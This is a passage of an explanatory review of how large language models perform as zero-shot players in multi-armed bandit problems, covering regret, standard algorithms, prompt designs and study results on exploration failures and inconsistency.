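# Large language models as zero-shot decision-makers in bandit problems: performance, inconsistency and algorithmic support

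## What a bandit problem is and how a language model plays one

In a multi-armed bandit problem, a decision-maker repeatedly chooses among options with unknown average rewards and sees only the reward from the option chosen. The name comes from the slot machine, or "one-armed bandit". A gambler faces a row of machines that look alike but pay out differently, and can find the best one only by putting money into them. William R. Thompson introduced the problem in 1933 with clinical trials in mind, where the options are treatments and testing a poor treatment means giving it to patients. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) describes modern uses, including choosing headlines, advertisements and prices on the web.

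More recently, researchers have put general-purpose language models in the gambler's place. They describe the problem in words, list the past choices and their rewards, and ask the model to choose. Developers already use such models as agents in tasks where each decision also affects what the agent learns, and the bandit problem separates that difficulty from most others. It also lets researchers compare the models with simple algorithms that have proven guarantees, which is rare in language model testing.

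### The problem and its measure

The standard version, the stochastic bandit, has $K$ options, called arms, and $T$ rounds. Each arm $a$ has a fixed mean reward $\mu(a)$ that the agent cannot see. In round $t$ the agent picks an arm $a_t$ and receives a random reward from it, but does not learn what the other arms would have given. In many experiments with language models, the reward is 1 with probability $\mu(a_t)$ and 0 otherwise.

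The problem is hard because the agent sees only the reward of the arm it chooses. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (Foster and Rakhlin, 2023) explains that if the agent saw every arm's reward in every round, it could do well by picking the arm with the best record. Instead, it must divide its rounds between picking arms to learn about them (exploration) and picking the arm that looks best on the data so far (exploitation).

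The usual measure of performance is regret, the reward lost by not always choosing the best arm. Writing $\mu^*$ for the mean reward of the best arm, Slivkins defines it as

$$R(T) = \mu^* \cdot T - \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mu(a_t)$$

and results normally concern its expected value, the average over many plays of the same problem. With two arms that pay 0.6 and 0.4 on average, an agent that spends 30 of 100 rounds on the worse arm has a regret of 30 × 0.2 = 6. Lucky or unlucky payoffs do not enter into it, because the formula uses the arms' true means. A good agent's regret still grows, but more and more slowly, so that the loss per round shrinks towards zero. Regret that grows in proportion to $T$ means that the agent goes on making the same mistakes at the same rate.

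The difficulty of a bandit problem depends largely on the gap, the difference in mean reward between the best arm and the second-best. The number of tries needed to tell two arms apart is on the order of one over the square of the gap. A problem with a gap of 0.2 therefore needs about six times as many tries per arm as one with a gap of 0.5, and almost any rule can look competent when tested on an easy problem.

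One common variant is the contextual bandit, in which the agent sees some information before each round and the best arm depends on it. Nie, Su and colleagues (2024), in *EVOLVE*, built one from a collection of film ratings. Each round brings a new user, described by age, occupation, home county and five numbers representing the user's tastes, and the agent recommends one of ten or thirty films. Because no single film suits everyone, the agent has to learn a rule that maps users to films. In an ordinary bandit, each arm's number of plays and average reward, $2K$ numbers in all, are enough to summarize the history. Harris and Slivkins (2025), in *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?*, point out that a contextual bandit may have no such short summary.

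In a dueling bandit, the agent picks two arms and learns only which one won the comparison, without receiving a numerical reward. Slivkins traces the idea to web search, where any score for a page of results is a crude guess at the user's satisfaction, but a search engine can determine much more reliably which of two pages of results is better.

### Four standard rules

The greedy rule tries each arm once and from then on always picks the arm with the highest average reward so far. Foster and Rakhlin show how it can fail with two arms. Arm 1 always gives a reward of 0.5. Arm 2 gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.75 and otherwise 0, so it is better by 0.25 a round on average. But one time in four, the first try of arm 2 gives 0. Its average is then 0 while arm 1's stays at 0.5, so the greedy rule never picks arm 2 again.

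This outcome can result from bad luck with the best arm or good luck with a poor one. Russo, Van Roy and colleagues (2017), in *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling*, consider three arms with true mean rewards of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 and an agent that starts with an estimate of 0.5 for each. If the worst arm gives a reward on its first two tries, its estimate rises above 0.5, the agent keeps playing it, and the estimate settles near 0.7. The estimates for the two better arms stay at 0.5 because the agent has not tried them.

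Epsilon-greedy fixes this by picking an arm at random with a small probability ε and following the greedy rule otherwise. It never abandons an arm for good, but the random picks keep losing reward. With ε fixed at 0.1, five arms and a gap of 0.2, they lose at least 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.016 of a reward per round, so regret grows in proportion to $T$, as *Online Learning* (2018), a survey of the field, notes. Shrinking ε over time reduces the growth to roughly $T^{2/3}$.

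Epsilon-greedy also picks arms to explore without using what the agent has learned about them. Russo and colleagues describe an agent that has played two arms a thousand times each, with average rewards of 0.6 and 0.4, and a third arm only five times, with two successes. The second arm is almost certainly not the best and the third might be, yet epsilon-greedy is equally likely to explore either.

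UCB, short for upper confidence bound, explores where the data are thin. It adds to each arm's average a bonus that shrinks as the arm is tried, and picks the highest total. In one common form, the score of arm $a$ after $t$ rounds is

$$\hat{\mu}(a) + \sqrt{\frac{\ln t}{n(a)}}$$

where $\hat{\mu}(a)$ is the arm's average reward so far and $n(a)$ the number of times the agent has played it. Suppose that after 25 rounds arm A has an average of 0.60 from 20 plays and arm B an average of 0.40 from 5.

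| Arm | Plays | Average | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| B | 5 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 1.20 |

Greedy stays with A, while UCB tries B because after only five plays B could still be the better arm. If B pays nothing in the next two rounds, its average falls to 0.29 and its score to about 0.97, against 1.01 for A, and UCB goes back to A. The size of the bonus varies. Slivkins gives the original version with a factor of 2 inside the square root, which increases exploration, while some experimenters replace the logarithm with a constant because it works well in practice. With that constant set to 1, B still scores higher than A after its first five plays, but only by 0.85 to 0.82.

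Thompson sampling serves a similar purpose but uses randomness. It keeps a probability distribution over each arm's possible mean, draws one value from each distribution, and plays the arm with the highest draw. When rewards are 0 or 1, an arm with $S$ successes and $F$ failures gets a Beta($S+1$, $F+1$) distribution, a curve over the values from 0 to 1 that narrows as the counts rise (*Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning*, 2026). In the example above, arm A has 12 successes and 8 failures and arm B has 2 and 3. The draw for B beats the draw for A about 22 per cent of the time, so Thompson sampling would play B with that probability, whereas UCB is certain to play it. In the three-arm example from Russo and colleagues, Thompson sampling picks the first arm with probability 0.82, the third with probability 0.18 and the second almost never. These are also the probabilities, given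 the data, that each arm is the best.

Regret under both UCB and Thompson sampling provably grows no faster than about $\sqrt{KT \log T}$. Slivkins also proves that no algorithm can do better than the order of $\sqrt{KT}$ on every problem, so little improvement is possible in the worst case. Making a game a hundred times as long raises the upper bound for these rules somewhat more than tenfold, while linear regret grows a hundredfold.

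### One round of play by a language model

When a language model plays, an ordinary computer program runs the game and the model supplies only the choice. The set-up of Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?*, is typical. One round goes as follows:

1. The program writes the task description. The model is in a room with five buttons, labeled blue, green, red, yellow and purple; each pays 1 or 0 with a fixed but unknown probability; there are so many rounds, and the goal is the largest total reward.
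2. It adds the history of choices and rewards so far.
3. It asks which button the model will press next and specifies a format for the answer, for instance the name of one color between two markers.
4. The model returns text. The program searches it for the markers and reads off the color.
5. The program draws a reward of 1 or 0 with that button's hidden probability, enters the choice and the reward in the history, and starts again from the first step with the longer prompt.

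The model itself does not change during play. Anything it "learns" about the buttons is in the prompt, and each request presents the whole problem again. Step 4 can fail because a reply without a readable answer does not count as a move. Harris and Slivkins left one small model out of their tests because it would not follow the instructions. The procedure is also expensive because every round takes a request. A run is one complete play from first round to last, so 20 runs of 500 rounds take 10,000 requests. Many studies are small for this reason.

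The history can take two forms. A raw history lists every round in order, for example: blue 1, green 0, red 1, yellow 0, purple 0, blue 0, red 1, blue 1. A summarized history of the same eight rounds is a table:

| Button | Times pressed | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Blue | 3 | 0.67 |
| Green | 1 | 0.00 |
| Red | 2 | 1.00 |
| Yellow | 1 | 0.00 |
| Purple | 1 | 0.00 |

The table drops the order of events, which carries no information when the payoffs are fixed. Nie and colleagues call such a form sufficient because the best possible agent does as well in the long run with the summary as with the full list. For an actual model, though, the two forms can be very different tasks. After 500 rounds, the raw list has 500 entries to count and average, while the table still has five rows. Krishnamurthy and colleagues suggest that arithmetic errors may be one reason models do badly with raw histories.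 A summary is therefore already a modest form of outside help, since the program has done the arithmetic. Some trials give more help by putting an algorithm's scores for each arm in the prompt.

Zero-shot use means giving the model instructions but no training or worked examples for the task. Its general training data may well still include discussions of bandit algorithms. Some prompts include a hint that a good strategy balances exploration and exploitation, which is meant to draw on this knowledge and still counts as zero-shot.

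Chain-of-thought prompting means asking the model to write out its reasoning before it answers, often with the phrase "Let's think step by step". The model's answer is then based on text that includes these steps, so it can use the counts and comparisons it has written down when it chooses an arm. Developers train reasoning models to write long chains of reasoning by default.

Temperature controls how random the model's choice of each next word is. At 0 the model always takes the most probable word, so the same prompt should produce the same answer. At 1 it draws words according to the probabilities it has computed. Krishnamurthy and colleagues use temperature 0 to isolate the model's deliberate exploration. At temperature 1, an unusual choice of arm may be just a random draw, and the randomness may change only the wording of the reply, not the arm. Another way to introduce randomness is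 to ask the model for a probability for each arm and have the program draw an arm using those probabilities. Harris and Slivkins found that temperature made no significant difference in their tests, but those tests asked the model for the best arm given a fixed history, which requires no exploration.

### Two ways to fail

Total reward is a poor way to score a player in short games. Suppose one arm has an average reward of 0.6 and four others have an average of 0.4. Over 100 rounds, always choosing the best arm earns about 60 and never choosing it earns about 40, while chance alone moves a single run's total up or down by about 5. Krishnamurthy and colleagues simulated the standard rules 1,000 times on this problem, and Thompson sampling's median total was only about 1.4 higher than greedy's. They therefore looked at which arms a player chose and defined two failures that show up sooner than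 differences in total reward.

A suffix failure is a run in which the player never chooses the best arm again after a given round. The suffix failure rate is the share of runs in which this happens, usually counted from the halfway point. In the same simulations, greedy had suffix failures in 48 per cent of runs, UCB in 2 per cent and Thompson sampling in 1 per cent. Greedy and Thompson sampling had earned nearly the same rewards, so this measure distinguishes them much more clearly.

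In a uniform-like failure, the opposite fault, the player keeps choosing all arms about equally and never settles on the better ones. It is measured by the share of rounds that went to the least-chosen arm, multiplied by the number of arms, $K$, and averaged over runs. Perfectly even play scores 1, and never choosing some arm scores 0. After 100 rounds, Greedy scored 0.05, UCB 0.18 and Thompson sampling 0.28. There is no fixed threshold for failure, but the warning sign is a score that stays well above those of the standard algorithms and does not fall as the rounds go by.

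Suffix failures matter because of what they do to regret in long games. Suppose that in a share $p$ of runs the player never returns to the best arm after round $s$. Each of the remaining $T-s$ rounds in such a run goes to some other arm, and every other arm is worse by at least the gap, $\Delta$. The run therefore loses at least $\Delta(T-s)$. The other runs, and the earlier rounds, can add to regret but cannot reduce it, so the average over all runs satisfies

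$$\mathbb{E}[R(T)] \ge p\,\Delta\,(T-s).$$

With $p = 0.6$, a gap of 0.2, 500 rounds and $s = 50$, regret is at least 0.6 × 0.2 × 450 = 54. The maximum possible regret in that game is 100 if all the inferior arms are equally bad. Doubling the length to 1,000 rounds raises the lower bound to 114. The bound grows linearly with $T$, and good play in the other 40 per cent of runs cannot offset it. The value of 0.6 is realistic, since it is close to what Krishnamurthy and colleagues observed for GPT-4 with a plain prompt.

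The derivation assumes that $p$ stays the same as the game gets longer. This can be proved for the greedy algorithm, but for a language model it is an inference. An experiment that stops at round 100 shows only that the model had not returned to the best arm by then, and a model at temperature 1 might return later. Longer runs would test this.

Uniform-like play also loses reward. With five arms and the same gap, perfectly even play loses 0.16 per round, or 80 over 500 rounds, so its loss also grows in proportion to $T$. The player has all the data needed to do better but fails to use them, whereas after a suffix failure it never collects the data that would correct its mistake.

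### Three kinds of inconsistency

Researchers call language models inconsistent decision-makers in at least three senses, which call for different tests.

Results can differ between runs of the same problem with the same prompt, partly because the rewards are random. UCB also does better in some runs than in others for this reason, and even at temperature 0, two runs of a language model diverge as soon as a button gives a reward in one but not in the other. Variation between runs is informative about the model when it is larger than that of a standard algorithm on the same problem, or when the experimenter holds the history fixed and gives the model the same prompt many times.

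A language model's results can also differ between wordings of the same problem, because the model reads the words. UCB uses only counts and averages, so it performs the same whether the arms are described as buttons or advertisements. Krishnamurthy and colleagues combined five two-way choices into 32 prompt designs: buttons or advertisements, a neutral text or a hint to explore, raw or summarized history, a single arm or a set of probabilities as the answer, and reasoning or none. Only the choice between buttons and advertisements is purely a change of wording. The hint adds advice and the summary does some of the calculation, so a change in performance from either may be a sensible response to better help.

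In the third sense, a model is inconsistent when its stated reasoning and its choice disagree within a single reply. For example, it might write that arm B has had too few tries to rule out, and then choose A. This differs from a mistake such as miscalculating an average and then choosing the arm that the wrong average supports. This kind of inconsistency is visible only when the model writes out its reasoning, and it affects whether a reader can use that reasoning to predict what the model will do next.

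## Simulated bandits played by models without help

In early 2024, Krishnamurthy and colleagues had three language models play complete bandit games, and several later studies reuse their test problem and measures of failure. The models were the June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and Meta's 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, which the researchers ran in compressed form on their own machines. All three are now several generations old, so the results show how models of that period performed with a text prompt.

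### Thirty-two prompts for one problem

The main bandit problem was the five-arm one from the simulations above, with a gap of 0.2, and most runs lasted 100 rounds. An easier version had four arms, one that gave a reward with probability 0.75 and three that did so with probability 0.25.

The 32 prompts came from five choices, and for each choice the researchers had a reason to think that departing from the basic prompt might help.

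| Choice | Basic prompt | Variation | Why it might help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario | Buttons to press | Advertisements to show | Websites use bandit algorithms for recommendations, so the wording may call them to mind |
| Framing | Neutral | Hint to balance exploration and exploitation | Same reason |
| History | Raw list | Summary by arm | The model may count and average badly, or not realize that it should |
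| Answer | One arm | A probability for each arm | The model may know good probabilities but be unable to draw from them |
| Reasoning | Answer only | Chain-of-thought | It helps in many other tasks |

The researchers ran the prompts that asked for a single arm at temperatures 0 and 1. They ran the prompts that asked for probabilities only at temperature 0, because the program already drew an arm at random from those probabilities. This gave 48 combinations of prompt and temperature. GPT-4 often gave no reasoning when the request for it appeared only in the opening instructions, so the researchers also wrote prompts for GPT-4 with a reminder at the end.

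Cost limited the number of runs. GPT-3.5 played all 48 combinations 20 times each, which took about 200,000 requests. GPT-4 was roughly ten times as expensive, so it played only ten representative combinations, ten times each with buttons and three times each with advertisements. Llama 2 played 32 combinations ten times each, only on the harder problem.

GPT-3.5 did worse than GPT-4 throughout, often much worse. Llama 2 did worse still and had suffix failures at least as often as the greedy rule, so the GPT-4 results are the informative ones.

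### The GPT-4 results

The table shows the ten GPT-4 combinations on the five-arm problem, with the standard rules for comparison. The evenness score measures uniform-like failure, with 1 meaning perfectly even play. "Greedy rounds" is the share of rounds in which the player chose an arm with the highest average so far. The reward score is the median over runs, on a scale where 0 is the mean reward of a poor arm and 1 is that of the best arm.

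| Player | Suffix failures | Evenness | Greedy rounds | Reward score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic prompt | 50% | 0.03 | 0.52 | 0.63 |
| Basic, temperature 1 | 40% | 0.04 | 0.46 | 0.70 |
| Basic, probabilities | 0% | 0.41 | 0.45 | 0.33 |
| Basic + reasoning | 50% | 0.09 | 0.78 | 0.35 |
| Basic + summary | 60% | 0.07 | 0.99 | 0.60 |
| Basic + hint | 70% | 0.05 | 0.59 | 0.45 |
| Hint, summary, reasoning | 30% | 0.09 | 0.93 | 0.68 |
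| The same, temperature 1 | 20% | 0.19 | 0.88 | 0.28 |
| The same, probabilities | 0% | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.37 |
| Hint, summary, reasoning with reminder | 0% | 0.33 | 0.69 | 0.47 |
| Greedy | 48% | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| UCB | 2% | 0.18 | 0.76 | 0.55 |
| Thompson sampling | 1% | 0.28 | 0.62 | 0.47 |

Only the last GPT-4 row counts as a success, because it has no suffix failures and its evenness is slightly above that of Thompson sampling. In seven of the other nine combinations, the model permanently stopped choosing the best arm in 20 to 70 per cent of runs.

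No single addition fixed the basic prompt. Reasoning alone left the failure rate at 50 per cent. The rate was 60 per cent with the summary and 70 per cent with the hint, but ten runs each are too few to show that either did harm. The changes also seem to interact, and Krishnamurthy and colleagues found it difficult to say which ones improve play and which make it worse.

The column of greedy rounds shows that, with a raw history, GPT-4 chose the arm with the best average so far in only about half of the rounds, so it was not even exploiting its data properly. With a table of averages, it chose that arm in 99 per cent of rounds, which made it almost identical to the greedy rule, with a similar rate of suffix failure. The summary apparently fixed the arithmetic but not the lack of exploration. GPT-4 explored about as much as UCB or Thompson sampling only when it also had the hint and the reminder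 to reason.

Both prompts that asked for probabilities, a basic one and one that summarized the history, led to the opposite failure. Choices stayed spread out over 200 rounds and 20 runs. The evenness score did not fall as it did for the standard algorithms, and earnings were much lower with both prompts.

On the easier problem, GPT-4 avoided suffix failures and earned large rewards with most prompts by playing greedily, which works well when the gap is wide. Krishnamurthy and colleagues use this to explain why Wu and colleagues (2024) reported that GPT-4 played well on a two-armed problem with a gap of 0.6, using a prompt much like the basic one.

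### Two peaks, and why the reward hides them

With the basic prompt, GPT-4's runs fell into two groups. In some, it settled on the best arm almost immediately and played it in nearly every round. In the others, it played the best arm a few times and then stopped choosing it. Few runs fell in between, whereas the runs of UCB and Thompson sampling clustered around a single value for how often they chose the best arm.

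The reward score does not show this at 100 rounds. Since the four poor arms have the same expected reward, the score equals the share of rounds spent on the best arm, apart from luck. Thompson sampling scored 0.47 because it was still exploring and had chosen the best arm in slightly less than half of its rounds. A player that always chooses the best arm in half of its runs and never chooses it in the rest averages 0.50, so the two look about equally good at that point.

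The standard algorithms pull ahead of the half-and-half player in longer runs. Gurjar, Ishmam and Marino (2026), in *DORA Explorer*, simulated them for 500 rounds on a problem with the same gap. Thompson sampling chose the best arm in 74 per cent of rounds and UCB in 82 per cent, while the half-and-half player would still choose it in 50 per cent. Krishnamurthy and colleagues ran GPT-4 with the basic prompt 20 times for 500 rounds each. More than 60 per cent of the runs had suffix failures, and the average reward was well below that of both algorithms.

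Among the GPT-4 prompts, the basic prompt at temperature 1 had the highest reward at round 100 (0.70), although it stopped choosing the best arm in four runs out of ten. The successful prompt ranked fifth.

Gurjar and colleagues also tested a more extreme case, in which Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from 2024, played 20 runs of 500 rounds at temperature 0 with no help. It had suffix failures in 90 per cent of runs, chose the best arm in 10 per cent of all rounds, and had an average regret of 90 out of a maximum of 100. A player would get the same results by picking one arm at the start of each run and never switching, if that arm were the best one in only two of the 20 runs.

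The two-peaked pattern is common but not universal. In *When Greedy Wins* (2025), a 7-billion-parameter model had a single, roughly bell-shaped peak before it was trained on bandit problems, and two peaks afterward.

### Looking at one round at a time

A suffix failure suggests that a player is too greedy, while even play suggests that it is not greedy enough. Krishnamurthy and colleagues tried to detect these tendencies directly, without running whole games. They produced 30-round histories by choosing arms at random, by running UCB, and by running Thompson sampling. They showed 50 histories of each kind to GPT-3.5 with four different prompts and asked for one choice each time. For each prompt, they recorded how often the model chose the arm with the best average and how often it chose an arm with the fewest tries.

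| Player | Random histories: best average / fewest tries | UCB histories: best average / fewest tries | Thompson histories: best average / fewest tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic prompt | 34% / 30% | 36% / 30% | 50% / 24% |
| Basic + reasoning | 50% / 12% | 84% / 0% | 58% / 4% |
| Basic + summary | 82% / 28% | 94% / 0% | 84% / 0% |
| Basic + hint | 20% / 60% | 18% / 38% | 22% / 38% |
| UCB | 84% / 46% | 66% / 9% | 55% / 26% |
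| Thompson sampling | 60% / 30% | 54% / 12% | 53% / 12% |

The model looks too greedy when the prompt includes the summary. With the hint, it appears to spread its choices too evenly, since it chose the leading arm about as often as random guessing among five arms would and favored the least-tried arm.

Krishnamurthy and colleagues judged the figures for the other two prompts to be within the range of the standard algorithms, yet both prompts fail in full games. The match is loose, since with the basic prompt the model chose the leading arm less often than either algorithm on every kind of history. But the algorithms give no fixed standard to compare with. UCB chose the least-tried arm in 46 per cent of the random histories and in only 9 per cent of the histories that UCB had produced. UCB makes up for the few tries an arm gets by chance in a random history, but in UCB's own histories an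 arm usually has few tries because it did badly.

The right rate of exploration therefore depends on the history, and a player's own earlier choices determine that history, so short probes of this kind cannot replace complete runs.

### How solid the one success is

The winning prompt was the best of ten, and each had only ten runs. If a prompt's true failure rate is $p$, it gets through ten runs without a failure with probability $(1-p)^{10}$. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives

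$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/10} \approx 0.26,$$

so a clean record in ten runs is still compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with failure in about a quarter of games. A prompt that failed one time in five would have a clean record 11 per cent of the time, and with several prompts in the contest one of them could easily have been lucky.

To get more reliable results, Krishnamurthy and colleagues ran the winning configuration 40 times, with 200 rounds per run. They did the same with a version that kept the hint and the reminder to reason but listed the raw history.

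| Player | Suffix failures | Evenness | Reward score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, summarized history | 3% | 0.29 | 0.54 |
| GPT-4, raw history | 12% | 0.11 | 0.65 |
| Greedy | 47% | 0.03 | 0.60 |
| UCB | 2% | 0.12 | 0.70 |
| Thompson sampling | 0% | 0.23 | 0.59 |

The winner failed in one of its 40 runs, which puts the upper limit on its true failure rate at about 11 per cent, far below the greedy rule's rate. Its round-by-round choices also looked right. It switched arms often, as Thompson sampling does, and in almost every run the share of rounds in which it chose the best arm rose slowly towards 1. It learned somewhat more slowly than UCB.

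The evidence that the summary was essential is weaker. Without it, five of 40 runs failed (12 per cent), against one with it. If the two prompts had the same true failure rate, a difference at least that large would occur about one time in five. The basic prompt failed in half of its ten runs, and the drop from that rate to that of the raw-history version with hint and reminder is larger and harder to attribute to chance. Judging by these counts, the hint and the reasoning accounted for much of the improvement, and the summary may have added the rest.

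Krishnamurthy and colleagues give two readings of the result and lean towards the second. The first, more favorable reading is that GPT-4 was able to explore when given a suitable prompt. The second is that its success depended on a program that had already reduced the history to one average per arm, which works with five arms and a hundred rounds. With very many arms, or in a contextual bandit with many kinds of user, each arm or combination of arm and user type comes up only a few times, so a table of averages is nearly as long as the history. Someone would then have to choose a statistical model, fit it outside the language model and paste the result into the prompt. Krishnamurthy and colleagues conclude that language models may need training to handle harder problems.

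The second reading has some independent support. Krishnamurthy and colleagues describe an experiment in which Park and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 and its successor GPT-4o the same five-arm problem for 100 rounds. The prompt asked for reasoning and for probabilities, and it presented past results after importance weighting, which scales up each result according to how unlikely the player was to choose that arm. Both models succeeded. Without the weighting, GPT-4 played too evenly and GPT-4o had suffix failures, so success again depended on a calculation done outside the model. However, asking for probabilities had gone badly in all the GPT-4 combinations that Krishnamurthy and colleagues tried, so a fault that looks general in one study may be due to that study's prompts.

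### Feedback in words

*TextBandit* (Lim, Damerla and colleagues, 2025) described rewards in words instead of numbers. After each choice of slot machine, the program told the model only whether it had earned a token, and the history was a list of sentences such as "Slot machine 1 won". The games had two to five machines. In the two-machine game, machine 1 paid with probability 0.30 and machine 2 with probability 0.65. Four small open models each played 500 runs of 25 rounds, and the prompt asked for a machine's number without any reasoning.

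| Player | Share of choices that went to the best arm |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 89.2% |
| Thompson sampling | 51.1% |
| UCB | 47.6% |
| Epsilon-greedy | 38.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 37.5% |
| Random choice | 31.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.6% |
| Phi-2 | 25.4% |

With 500 runs per model, luck does not explain differences this large. Three of the four models did worse than UCB, and two of them did no better than guessing. They tended to stay with whichever machine they picked first, even when it was not the best.

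The 89 per cent reported for Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters from the Chinese company Alibaba, is harder to accept. Random choice would be right half of the time with two machines and a fifth of the time with five, and the average over two, three, four and five machines is 32 per cent. The figures for the standard rules therefore seem to combine all four games. Yet Lim and colleagues report that Qwen3-4B did outstandingly well with two machines and much like the other models with three and five, which does not fit an overall rate of 89 per cent. If that figure comes mainly from the two-machine game, comparing it with Thompson sampling's 51 per cent is unfair.

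A model could also get such a score without learning, simply by habitually answering "2", because Machine 2 was the better machine. Swapping the machines between runs would rule this out.

Lim and colleagues suggest that the larger Qwen model overthinks, and that it took exceptionally long because it kept trying to reason when it was prompted to give only a number. If so, its low score is weak evidence of how well it would play if allowed to reason. Reasoning was part of the only prompt that worked for GPT-4.

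### Thirty-two actions and tables of numbers

Kim (2026), in *Integrating Contextual Causal Deep Networks and LLM-Guided Policies for Sequential Decision-Making*, used a contextual bandit with far more options. Each action includes or leaves out each of five treatments, which gives $2^5 = 32$ actions. Kim compared Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, choosing zero-shot, with a greedy policy and a form of Thompson sampling. This form switches off random parts of a neural network for each prediction, so that predictions vary more where the network is less certain. Kim tested the three policies in a simulated environment and on three public data sets, covering Boston house prices, wine quality and adult incomes.

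Gemini had the highest median regret, and on most tasks it almost never chose the best action according to the study's own model. The greedy policy chose that action every time on the wine and income data but only 5 per cent of the time on the Boston data.

Two problems weaken the comparison. Differences between the policies' outcomes were often not statistically significant, so a higher median does not always mean a reliably worse policy. Data on houses, wines and incomes also do not record what 32 different treatments would have done, so the best action has to come from a fitted model. This gives a policy built on such a model an advantage over one that receives only text. The results do support Kim's narrower conclusion that the language model lacked the numerical precision for this kind of task.

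Berdica, Acero and colleagues (2026) reached a similar result in *When Do We Need LLMs?*, which tested the older open models Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 on artificial film recommendations. When the reward was a linear function of numbers, LinUCB, a version of UCB that fits a linear formula to the context, had lower regret than every method that used a language model. When the reward depended on the meaning of a text, the method with the lowest regret used a language model to predict the rewards and a UCB-style rule to make the choice. The study uses "zero-shot" for a control in which the model sees no past rounds, so the control's scores don't measure how well a model learns from a history.

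### What newer models do

Most of the detailed evidence on complete bandit games comes from models released in 2023 and 2024 and from small open models. *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026) tested somewhat later models, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 and a DeepSeek model, in games with two arms. When one arm was clearly better and the sampling settings allowed little randomness, the models chose it in 95 to 98 per cent of rounds and rarely went back to check the other. This resembles GPT-4's near-greedy success on the easier problem, but does not show how these models would do with five arms and a narrow gap. Harris and Slivkins included reasoning models, but they tested exploration and exploitation separately, not in complete games.

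*Explore or Confirm?* (Karim and Keon, 2026) is the closest test of 2026 models. It sets a search problem that imitates a laboratory looking for a good protein. Each candidate is a string of four letters from an alphabet of twenty, so there are 160,000, and each has a fixed true value. Only 7 per cent of candidates work, and the program rejects requests to measure the rest. The model has 15 rounds of four measurements. A measurement returns the true value plus noise of about 7 per cent, and about 15 per cent of measurements fail. At the end the model names one candidate, and its score is that candidate's true value. The prompt contains the task and the full history, and the model has no tools.

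This is close to a bandit problem with a fixed budget in which only the final choice counts. Measuring a good candidate again only helps to check whether its earlier result was luck, and it uses up a measurement that could have gone to a new candidate.

Karim and Keon used one artificial set of values, which they call the grid, and two sets from real protein experiments with the letters scrambled so that no model could answer from memory. They compared the models with simple fixed rules. One rule repeatedly tries small changes to its best candidate by guesswork. Another also fits a simple formula to its measurements to decide what to try next. The table gives the share of measurements that went to candidates already tried, and the true value of the final choice, for the grid and the protein GB1. The best possible value is 8.76 on both.

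| Player | Repeats, grid | Final choice, grid | Repeats, GB1 | Final choice, GB1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 75% | 7.62 | 63% | 4.78 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94% | 7.70 | 92% | 1.12 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 91% | 7.76 | 96% | 0.84 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 44% | 7.67 | 19% | 6.36 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14% | 7.69 | 11% | 4.90 |
| Guessing rule | 24% | 7.87 | 1% | 6.09 |
| Formula-fitting rule | 38% | 7.93 | 23% | 5.61 |

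All five models finished behind both rules on the grid. The margins are modest because every search starts from a candidate worth 6.87. Karim and Keon also tuned the guessing rule's number of repeats afterwards, an advantage the models did not have. The formula-fitting rule did even better than the guessing rule, and it learned only from its own readings. GPT-6.1 Sol finished ahead of the guessing rule on GB1, but the margin may be due to chance.

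The models went wrong in different ways. Opus 4.7, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1 mostly remeasured the same few candidates. On GB1, DeepSeek tried an average of 2.4 different candidates per search of 60 measurements. When Karim and Keon removed the noise, all three models still used at least half of their measurements on repeats, so noisy readings do not account for the repetition. Gemini 3.1 Pro searched about as widely as the guessing rule, but in 78 per cent of its grid searches it finally chose a candidate it had measured only once, whose reading may have been lucky.

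More reasoning did not fix either fault. Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes wrote more than 16,000 tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, before placing a single round of orders. Opus 4.7 and Gemini 2.5 Flash still used most of their measurements on repeats when reasoning was switched on.

Karim and Keon also gave the three models that kept repeating candidates a table of each candidate's readings and average, but this didn't help either, changing the share of repeats by at most five percentage points. A list of ten untried candidates worked much better, and on GB1 it raised the value of Gemini 2.5 Flash's and DeepSeek's final choices by more than three units. These models had apparently run out of new candidates to suggest, since without the list they had to generate each one themselves and the program rejected most of their suggestions.

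That explanation cannot apply to a five-arm bandit, where the prompt lists every option. Gemini 3.1 Pro's fault, choosing an option because of one lucky reading, might still occur there. When the greedy rule settles on a poor arm, it does so for the same reason. Testing the newest models for 500 rounds or more on the five-arm problem with a gap of 0.2 would show whether they do this too.

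## Experiments that change only arm names, arm order or sampling settings

GPT-4's play on the five-button problem changed with the prompt, but several of those prompts also gave advice or did part of the arithmetic. A stricter test of consistency keeps the rewards fixed and changes only a detail that a bandit algorithm would ignore, such as the arms' names or their order in the prompt. If the model's results then differ over enough repeated games to rule out luck, changing that detail caused the difference.

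### Names that suggest a reward

Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026), in *Semantic Bandits*, gave models three arms with mean rewards of 75, 50 and 25, and ten rounds to play. They used four kinds of names:

- neutral names, which were random strings such as "f4tjo5"
- sentiment names, such as "excellent", "standard" and "awful"
- rank names: "Highest Reward", "Intermediate Reward" and "Lowest Reward"
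- world-knowledge names, such as "Productive Grassland", "Rocky Hills" and "Arid Desert" for fields to plant, or items of clothing to recommend in a warm or cold climate

In the helpful version, the best arm had the best-sounding name, while in the misleading version the best and worst arms swapped names. The prompt presented the game as an explicit bandit problem, a farmer's choice of field, or a website's choice of clothes to recommend. Each model played ten runs per condition, with the arms in a new order each time.

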